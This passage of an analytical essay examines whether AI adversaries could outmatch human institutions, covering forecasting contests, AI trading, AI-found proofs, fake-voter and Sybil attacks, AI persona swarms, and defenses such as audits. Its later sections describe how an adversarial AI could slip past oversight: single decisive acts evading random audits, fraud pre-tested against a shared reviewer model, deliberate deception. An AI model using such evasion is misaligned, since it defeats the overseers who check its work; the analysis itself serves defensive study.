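| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models did hardly better than someone who always answered 50% when they weren't given the market price. They did much better when they were given it, but would have done better still by copying it. This shows that a machine's forecasting score can come mostly from knowledge that other people pooled. It does not show that specialized systems, which do far more research, would forecast badly without a market. The superforecasters also saw market prices and referred to them in their written explanations.

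Dominus then tested 527 entries statistically against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test was strict because it used the market price on the date forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the price from ten days earlier that participants saw. The leading entries would have a larger advantage over that earlier price.

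Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close to beating the later price. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, their average squared error was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Ignoring the other 525 tests, Dominus calculates p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, and argues that this is fair because other people had singled out these two beforehand.

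That argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The institute chose the superforecasters for their record from before ForecastBench existed. It drew attention to Cassi because Cassi's system topped the leaderboard, largely on the same questions that Dominus tested. Testing the highest scorer out of hundreds on the results that put it there makes luck look like skill.

Good Judgment summarizes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based sources. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, for example by giving a September 2025 cut a probability of 100% when the market was in the low 90s. But the cut was only about 1.09 times as likely under a forecast of 100% as under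 one of 92%, so this single success is weak evidence that the superforecasters were more accurate.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of these problems, because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. Ten professional forecasters play against the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team, and it then scores the two teams against each other. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's score in every season:

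| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The scores are logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a probability about a quarter of one percent lower. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, so chance could easily explain it. However, the margin of error calculated from the same figures is roughly six points either way, so either group could have had a modest advantage.

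Pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. In the spring, Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, but the two teams scored almost the same. The best bot alone was 4.5 points behind the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots were about two points behind. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often had larger margins on the questions where they did better.

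Larger teams of bots did worse. In the summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind the ten best. A median follows the majority, so a few good forecasters cannot make up for many weak ones. Many of the bots were also closely related. In the spring, more than sixty of the 173 belonged to Metaculus and used the same instructions with different models or settings. A human institution that gave every employee an equal vote on every forecast would have a similar problem, but it could instead pick its best forecasters by their records, as Metaculus did with the bots.

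In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions, humans finished first and second in spring 2026, and a system from the company Preseen came third. By August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer contest, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes these contests as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

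Specialized systems account for much of this success. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler Metaculus bot, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, placed 33rd of 1,130 participants in the spring, but it also placed 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

A machine that forecasts only as accurately as a team of humans can still be more useful, because it is faster and cheaper. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. An adversary with such a system could compare thousands of possible plans, even if the system judged each one no better than a good human team would.

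Forecasting contests are weaker evidence about whether an AI adversary could choose the right plan. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Planning depends on such questions because a planner has to know what would follow from each possible action. Forecasting tournaments also have no opponent trying to make the forecasters wrong, and their organizers choose the questions, whereas an institution facing a new kind of attack first has to work out what to ask.

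Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists skeptical of imminent superintelligence, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams. They think these events involve too much chance for anyone to forecast them much better than the best humans already do. The results so far fit that prediction, but they would also fit if AI were near human level now and went on to surpass it. Contests over the next year or two should help show which explanation is right.

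### Do AI traders make money?

Some AI companies report large trading profits, although no forecaster has demonstrably beaten the market price on ForecastBench. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, which would mean doubling the money roughly every two weeks. Another company claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25%.

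Ordinary models did much worse in a public test. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes, and make decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. On Polymarket, where they could choose among all the markets, they lost about 1% on average over a shorter period. More research was not associated with better results.

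That test may understate what AI can now do, since its models had little special preparation for forecasting and better models have since appeared. The founder's story may make AI look too capable, because people whose bots lost everything have little reason to mention it at a conference. The successes that become public are therefore a poor guide to how a typical AI trader does.

The large profit and the ForecastBench result could both be accurate. ForecastBench scores a system on every question in its set, and about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little to correct. A trader can ignore thousands of sensible prices and bet only on the few that look wrong. Alexander attributes much of the AI traders' success to speed and persistence, because a bot can search hundreds of small markets every week for mistakes that would take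 a person hours to find. The founder did not expect to repeat the profit, since the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rival bots had begun to compete for the rest.

Profit is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, a market price of 50 cents, and a forecaster who says 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market, but buying at 50 cents still earns an expected 10 cents per contract, because the true probability is also above the market price.

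The reverse can happen as well. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes with true probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market puts them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster at 64%, 32% and 4%. By squared error, the forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market. But a well-known betting rule, the Kelly criterion, would divide each dollar among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast, and the expected loss is 28 cents:

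0.64/0.80 × (0.10 − 0.80) + 0.32/0.10 × (0.10 − 0.10) + 0.04/0.10 × (0.80 − 0.10) = −0.28.

Gu and colleagues prove that a different rule makes an expected profit whenever a forecaster is more accurate than the price and trades are small enough not to move it much. For squared error, the rule is to buy or sell each contract in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price. In the example, the trader would sell the first contract, buy the second and sell the third. With one contract for each full point of difference, the expected profit is

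(−0.16) × (−0.70) + 0.22 × 0 + (−0.06) × 0.70 = 0.07.

A month of real-money trading on Kalshi gave encouraging results, but the trial was short and one of the researchers works for Kalshi.

An adversary would need only a few good bets to raise money this way, even if it could not beat the market in general.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters have been bad at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

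On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which the company's AI model Claude had helped find. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that the important zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) all lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

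Mathematicians had worked for 167 years on the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. In 1914 G. H. Hardy proved that infinitely many of the zeros lie on the line, and by 2020 others had proved that more than five-twelfths of them do. Computers had checked the first twelve trillion and found no exception. None of this came close to a proof for all the zeros.

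Mathematicians mostly worked on the problem alone or in small groups, so it would be misleading to describe the whole profession as a team that lost to Claude. Many avoided the problem because they could spend a career on it and have nothing to publish. They shared knowledge by publishing results that others could build on, but nobody organized tens of thousands of experts to spend ten years on this one question, which is the scenario in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. Claude also relied on people. It had learned its mathematics from what they had written, and Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

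Even so, the result fits Grace's example of a problem slightly too hard for every mathematician alive. More mathematicians of the same ability might not have helped for a long time, but one person working with an AI succeeded. An institution cannot assume that an adversary will fail to solve a problem just because many clever people have failed.

People could check the proof much faster than they could have found it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read it. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it and a 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25.

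The mathematicians did not have to trust Claude, because a proof in Lean is either valid or not, whatever produced it. They still had to check that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short enough for people to read.

### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

Most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis went into finding an argument. In October 2026, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had converted an existing argument, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, into a form that a computer could check.

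Groups describe symmetry, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. About a hundred mathematicians developed the original proof over several decades, in hundreds of articles totaling about 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, announced in 1983 that it was complete. But one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Few people ever understood the whole proof, and some experts worried that nobody would be able to check it once they died.

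Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished the job in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The nearest human comparison is the computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a single major step in the classification. A team led by Georges Gonthier completed it in 2012 after six years of work. The original proof was 255 pages long, so the team averaged about one page every nine days. Axiom's agents averaged 625 pages a day, roughly 5,000 times the speed.

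That ratio exaggerates the difference in ability. Gonthier's team had to build many of its basic tools, while the agents had better software and much larger libraries of checked mathematics, which people had spent years creating. The agents also had the finished human proof to follow, though it contained mistakes. The work was easy to divide, since different agents could take different theorems and a computer could immediately reject faulty pieces.

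The errors they found had remained even though hundreds of authors, referees and readers had examined parts of the proof for decades. Referees tend to pay most attention to the steps that look doubtful, so even a pool of them can miss the same plausible error. A computer checks every step equally thoroughly.

Neither achievement shows what AI can do without direction. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, is a better test. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not published. No solution was longer than twelve pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

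OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system that combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine but cost $1,888. Its advantage may have come partly from the variety of its models and partly from using far more computing power. With only ten problems, a difference of two could also be luck. A system that used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none.

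The problems came from working mathematicians, which makes the test more realistic than an exam. But the organizers knew that each problem had a fairly short solution, whereas researchers often don't know whether a problem has a solution. Citation remained a weakness. Reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers gave enough credit to earlier human work, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

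Solutions in ordinary mathematical prose do not come with a computer check, so thirty expert reviewers met for two days to judge them. Grading therefore took about sixty person-days of expert work for at most fifty answers, ten of which had cost $36 to produce.

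## How one actor can corrupt the pool

In Kasparov's game against the World, Microsoft threw out a suspicious vote to guard against manipulation. Anyone who could cast enough false votes could make the World team play badly, even without being good at chess. An adversary can likewise weaken an institution without reasoning better than its members. It can pose as many participants, send decision-makers more than they can read, or persuade members into all making the same mistake.

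### How many false voters it takes

In the earlier example of 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 vote correctly and 40.4 vote wrongly, so the correct answer leads by about 20 votes. If 20 false voters join and always choose the wrong answer, the expected result is nearly a tie.

| False voters added | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
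| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 30 | 16% |
| 40 | 2% |

If *N* honest judges are each right with probability *p*, it takes *N*(2*p* − 1) false voters to produce an expected tie. This number grows in proportion to the size of the jury, so when *p* is 60%, it is always one false voter for every five honest judges. A crowd of 10,500 people who are each right 51% of the time is also 98% accurate, but 210 false voters, or one for every fifty members, can cancel its expected lead. Large crowds of barely informed people are therefore especially easy to corrupt.

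An adversary who can bribe or threaten existing judges needs to control slightly fewer judges, because each one corrupted also removes an honest vote. Corrupting 17 of the 101 leaves 84 honest judges, of whom about 50 vote correctly, so the expected result is again a tie.

### Agreement when some members lie

When members exchange reports before they decide, a dishonest one can also tell different people different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined generals around a city who communicate by messenger and must agree on whether to attack or retreat, although some are traitors. They proved that if the messages are unsigned, a group can tolerate *f* traitors only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members.

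A group of three cannot reliably agree on a plan if one member is a traitor. Suppose a commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but a second lieutenant claims that the commander said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave conflicting orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. With four members, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the accurate reports outnumber the false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three honest lieutenants compare the same reports and reach the same decision.

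Members must pass on reports of reports to protect against more than one traitor. The paper's method takes 9 messages to send one order safely among four members with one possible traitor, but 3,609 among ten members with three. Unforgeable signatures remove the need for at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors, because a commander who signs two conflicting orders leaves proof of the lie.

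The theorem guarantees that honest members agree with one another, but they can still agree on a wrong answer. A group of 101 can tolerate 33 traitors and still agree, but we have seen that 17 are enough to make the jury's verdict no more accurate than a coin toss. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is bad. That is less reassuring for a jury, where one answer is wrong and the honest judges may split 61 to 40.

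### When identities are free

The generals also know who sent each message. In an open computer network, one participant may appear under many names. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur called this a Sybil attack and showed that, unless a central authority vouches for identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities, and each dishonest participant can present *g* of them, then by Douceur's formula the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/*g* of dishonest participants. With φ at one-third and *g* at 100, that is one participant in 300, though the exact figure is closer to one in 200 because the false identities also enlarge the total. Signatures don't solve this problem, because they can prove that two messages came from the same key but not that two keys belong to different people.

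A network can try to make identities hard to create by requiring each participant to solve a puzzle that takes computing power. But an adversary with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as a thousand members. The network also has to test everyone at the same time, or one computer can solve the puzzles for one identity after another. If members can vouch for newcomers, an adversary that controls enough accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

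Douceur's reasoning about computers applies more widely. Two participants can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one participant could not do alone. An agency could expose a human fraudster posing as a hundred applicants by interviewing them all by video at the same time, because one person cannot hold a hundred calls at once. An AI running a hundred copies of itself might pass this test.

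### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The public sent more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press report, gives the breakdown:

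| Source of fake comments | Number | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors for a broadband-industry campaign | 8.5 million | for |
| One 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | against |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | against |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the contractors were hired to collect real comments by offering prizes such as gift cards, but they made up responses under real people's names. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The 19-year-old, a college student, used automated software and false names.

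None of this required AI that could write. Fortune (2018) reported that most of the comments used identical language, came from temporary or duplicate addresses, or appeared to be the work of spambots. A language model could now word each comment differently.

The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, explained in FCC letters to senators (2018) that the agency neither counted comments for and against nor verified who had sent them. It considered their substance and did not rely on comments that merely stated a position. It invited people whose names had appeared on false comments to file a statement in the public record. Pai wrote that any false comments had not affected the decision.

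If so, the fraud failed because the number of comments didn't matter, but then the four million or so genuine comments also counted for little unless they contained an argument. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel voted against the repeal and condemned "the corrupt process" in her *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, Dissenting* (2017). According to its internal documents, the industry campaign also aimed to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover", which did not depend on changing anyone's mind. Apparent public support can help officials defend a decision they already favor. The case is a poor test of what a one-sided flood of fake comments would do, since 8.5 million supported repeal and 9.3 million opposed it.

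Other agencies have the same weakness. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) describes a survey of people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, an estimated 5% to 30% had not sent the comment. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Bloomberg found comments in the names of dead people among nearly 12,000 that supported a rule on retirement savings.

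### Identity checks and random juries

Identity checks would have stopped most of the 2017 fraud if they had confirmed that the named person sent the comment, since many of the names were real. But Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks endanger privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules also put dissidents and whistleblowers at risk, and an agency investigating a powerful company may need to hear from them.

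One compromise is to verify people once and then let them take part anonymously. This protects whistleblowers better, though it still excludes people without documents. It also makes the authority that issues the credentials a valuable target, because an adversary who corrupts it can create any number of fake voters.

Courts choose jurors at random from a list. An adversary cannot volunteer for such a jury, so it has to get its false identities onto the list beforehand, which means the list still needs identity checks. If 10,000 of the million names on a register are false, a random panel of 101 will include about one of them on average, while all 10,000 could join an open online meeting.

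Random selection excludes nearly all honest people too, including the experts and the people the decision affects most. Anyone missing from the register cannot be selected, and people who cannot leave work or children may have to decline. A small panel is also easier to bribe once the adversary knows who is on it, so keeping the names secret until the panel has decided helps.

### More than anyone can read

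Reading 22 million comments at one minute each would take one person about 183 years of full-time work. Comments in that volume can do damage without persuading anyone, by burying the few that matter or making an agency miss a deadline.

An adversary can cause long delays by pushing submissions only slightly above what an institution can review. Suppose an office can review 100 applications a day and normally receives 90. If an adversary sends 20 false ones each day, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 200 days it reaches 2,000, and each new applicant waits an extra 20 working days, even though fewer than one in five applications are false. AI makes such attacks easier because, as in the First Proof contest, it reduces the work of producing material more than the work of judging it.

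Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on the US government's main comment website with a single comment. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that a person who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. Their test raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a different rule, when the true number was about 164,000. The site's operator has since removed the question that asked how many people a commenter represented.

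Marcum and Paine both used to read public comments as federal officials. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), they note that the law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments, and that high totals can hide the few with useful information.

Limits on volume protect readers, but they are hard to design. If an agency accepts only the first 10,000 comments, a fast adversary can fill the quota within seconds and shut out everyone else. A limit per person works only if the agency can tell people apart. A fee of $1 per comment would have cost the student $7.7 million, but it would have tripled the cost of the industry's fake comments to $12.7 million, which large companies could still pay. The fee would also discourage honest people with little money. The agency could refund genuine commenters, but someone would first have to identify them.

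An institution can also admit only claims it can check, and count each argument once however many people send it. An adversary then gains nothing by repeating a claim, and in Han's card puzzles such checking let small models beat a much larger one. But checking takes time, which an adversary can exploit by sending many different false claims instead of repeating one. The rule also excludes honest people who cannot prove what they know, such as an engineer who saw a colleague alter a safety test but kept no copy. Some decisions also depend partly on what the public wants, so a comment without evidence may still be relevant.

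### Coordinated AI personas

Identity checks and random selection give little protection when an adversary persuades real members. If each of the 101 judges has a one-in-six chance of being talked into the wrong answer, their individual accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. If they all hear the same misleading argument, their errors also become more correlated.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that one actor could use AI to corrupt the pool with swarms of invented people. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, and work across platforms with little human oversight. Such a swarm could make a view look popular among unconnected people, so readers would treat its messages as independent evidence even though they all came from one source. A manipulated market price can mislead people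 in a similar way.

The paper presents these warnings as conditional and cites evidence that earlier campaigns had little effect. In Russia's human-run 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI removes some of the limits on cost and speed, but producing more messages may not help if most people never see them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of swarms are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes these from groups of fake personas that mostly follow human direction.

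Small experiments have measured some of the effects. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual and value questions with three AI agents over four rounds. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them throughout. They moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations further than when only one agent disagreed at first and the others switched sides later. Effects on value questions were smaller and less consistent.

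Lee and Lee attribute this to the agents' agreement, but three opponents also supply more arguments than one, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations. But when agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested influence on a whole group. People and AI agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds and tried to agree on a description of an abstract shape. When one participant in eight was an agent, the agents tended to adopt the people's language, and the group agreed more than groups made up only of people. When a third were agents, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the final descriptions, and agreement was 23% weaker. When three-quarters were agents, they supplied all the concepts. Groups led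 by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents talked about triangles and squares.

Nobody had told the agents to work together. They used similar language from the start because they ran on the same model, and in the early rounds they adopted less of their partners' wording than people did. So the similarity that makes copies of a model poor independent judges can also make them an effective bloc. But the shape had no correct description and the agents had no hostile aim, so the experiment cannot show how easily a bloc could mislead people about facts they care about.

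To guard against manipulation by one actor, institutions can have members record their judgments privately before they discuss a question or hear from outsiders. A sudden shift in one direction afterwards would be visible, though a good argument could also cause one. Courts sometimes go further and isolate jurors completely, which protects them from manipulation but also keeps out accurate information that the court has missed.

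Websites can look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues favor this approach because it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are true. But genuine protest movements also post in bursts and copy one another's slogans, so a strict detector will silence some of them. A swarm can also learn to vary its timing and wording.

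## What changes when the institution uses AI too

An agency that faces millions of fake comments or a fast hacker can use AI too. Some copies of an AI model could sort the comments while others searched the agency's software for flaws. Comparing an AI adversary with unaided people therefore overstates the adversary's advantage, unless something stops the institution from using AI as effectively as its opponent.

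### The case that AI will strengthen institutions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI is not, in any useful sense, "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". They think that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power through tools. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters.

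They concede that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they expect few real tasks to be like this, because most work doesn't need very fast reactions or calculation. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people stay in charge of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think defenders have some advantages. An institution can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own systems before an attack, and it can examine the inner workings of the AI systems it runs. Many safeguards work regardless of an AI's goals. The institution can give each system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when it exceeds a limit.

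"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that organizations will take decades to adopt AI for important decisions, and that they will test each system on less important work first. The paper's newsletter, which has the same name, later said that readers who had warmed to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. The thesis is mainly about how people and organizations adopt AI, so better models alone do not refute it.

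Glen Weyl adds a reason to expect an isolated AI to do badly. According to the Harvard Gazette, he argues that digital systems separated from people become dangerous because they lack stabilizing feedback, and less useful because they are not part of how people produce things. That may be true of an AI with no outside contact, but an adversary that trades, does paid work or deceives people gets plenty of feedback.

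The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group sees no reason for ability to peak at the human level. In forecasting, for example, superforecasters surpassed earlier experts, and better methods of combining forecasts then surpassed individual superforecasters. If AI keeps improving, more kinds of work may become like chess, where the human partner adds little.

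The group agrees that access limits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level. But ordinary computer security assumes that people know which programs they can trust, and that no enemy will devote a government's resources to an attack. Neither assumption holds against a highly capable misaligned AI. The group therefore compares the problem to espionage, where an agency must first make sure that its own agents are loyal.

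### How delay and computing power affect the gap

Slow adoption keeps untested AI away from important decisions, but it also leaves an institution with worse AI than an adversary that adopts new models immediately. Suppose the capacity of the adversary's AI grows *g*-fold a year, and the institution always has what the adversary had *L* months earlier. The adversary's capacity is then larger by a factor of

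*g*^(*L*/12).

| Yearly growth | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourfold | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Tenfold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. The rate would be roughly fourfold if spending on hardware stopped growing. If the institution adopts new models *L* months after the adversary, the adversary's advantage stays at the same ratio while growth is steady, and the institution catches up *L* months after growth stops. If growth speeds up, the same delay leaves the institution further behind. To keep the adversary's advantage to twofold, the institution can be six months late at fourfold growth but only 3.6 months late at tenfold.

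More computers can make up for some delay. Because the adversary's capacity grows tenfold a year, an institution with five times the capacity the adversary had a year ago still has only half of what the adversary has now. To match the adversary, it would have to cut the delay to 8.4 months. Renting current chips also helps, because an institution that runs year-old software on new hardware misses only the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms.

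The institution may also have to spread its capacity over more places. A 2026 consultation by the US National Academies notes that defenders must protect every asset all the time, while an attacker needs only one success. A defender with five times the attacker's capacity, divided equally among a hundred targets, has a twentieth of the attacker's capacity at whichever one the attacker chooses. Sharing helps a great deal, because one repair to widely used software can protect all hundred.

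Extra computers may not help an institution whose older model cannot do the task. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a simulated computer network with stronger security than the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the public versions might have refused. But a defender using GPT-5.6 Sol might miss a route that a newer model finds within hours, however many copies the defender runs.

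Buying the latest model does not end the delay either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace and that much adoption bypasses institutions. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

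These figures don't show that hospitals or agencies can defend themselves with AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may catch a mistake, but the hospital hasn't tested the chatbot or arranged for anyone to monitor it. Such informal use can even help an adversary if staff paste confidential files into a system the adversary controls.

### Whether people can follow the AI's work

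Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve everything an institution's AI does will usually fail, because the person approves actions without really checking them or the institution loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring, and AI that passes uncertain or risky cases to people.

Suppose an agency's AI decides 10,000 cases a day and a person needs ten minutes to review one. Reviewing all of them would take more than 200 people, but two people could check a random 1%. If an adversary corrupts 300 decisions, that check has a 95% chance of including at least one. If it corrupts a single decision, the chance is 1%. Random audits therefore work much better against repeated fraud than against one decisive act, such as approving the shipment of a dangerous pathogen. The agency can have people review every case of that kind if it can identify them in advance.

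Reviewers also have to be able to recognize a bad decision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the problem. This error was unintentional, and deliberate deception by an AI would presumably be harder to catch.

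Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI also helps detect deception, though they accept that the value of looking inside a model depends on how well researchers learn to interpret it. People can test some of an AI's answers without following its reasoning, but they have no such test for others, such as a recommendation to trust a particular company.

### When both sides use the same model

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents that seem independent may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. The problem can affect a whole institution if its staff, its auditors and the adversary all use the same model.

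Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of fraudulent applications. If an agency uses three such reviewers whose errors are independent, only 0.1% of fraudulent applications get past all three. If the three are copies that miss the same applications, 10% get through. An adversary with its own copy can test thousands of applications privately and submit only those the copy misses, all of which will pass. If the agency instead used a reviewer whose errors were independent of the copy's, this testing would not help the adversary, and the reviewer would still catch 90% of the fraudulent applications.

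Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree by chance one-third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

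*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. An AI auditor might therefore be too lenient toward an adversary that reasons similarly.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It comes from multiple-choice tests, and some of the agreement may be due to faulty answer keys, where two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong. Experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna showed that mixing models still helps somewhat.

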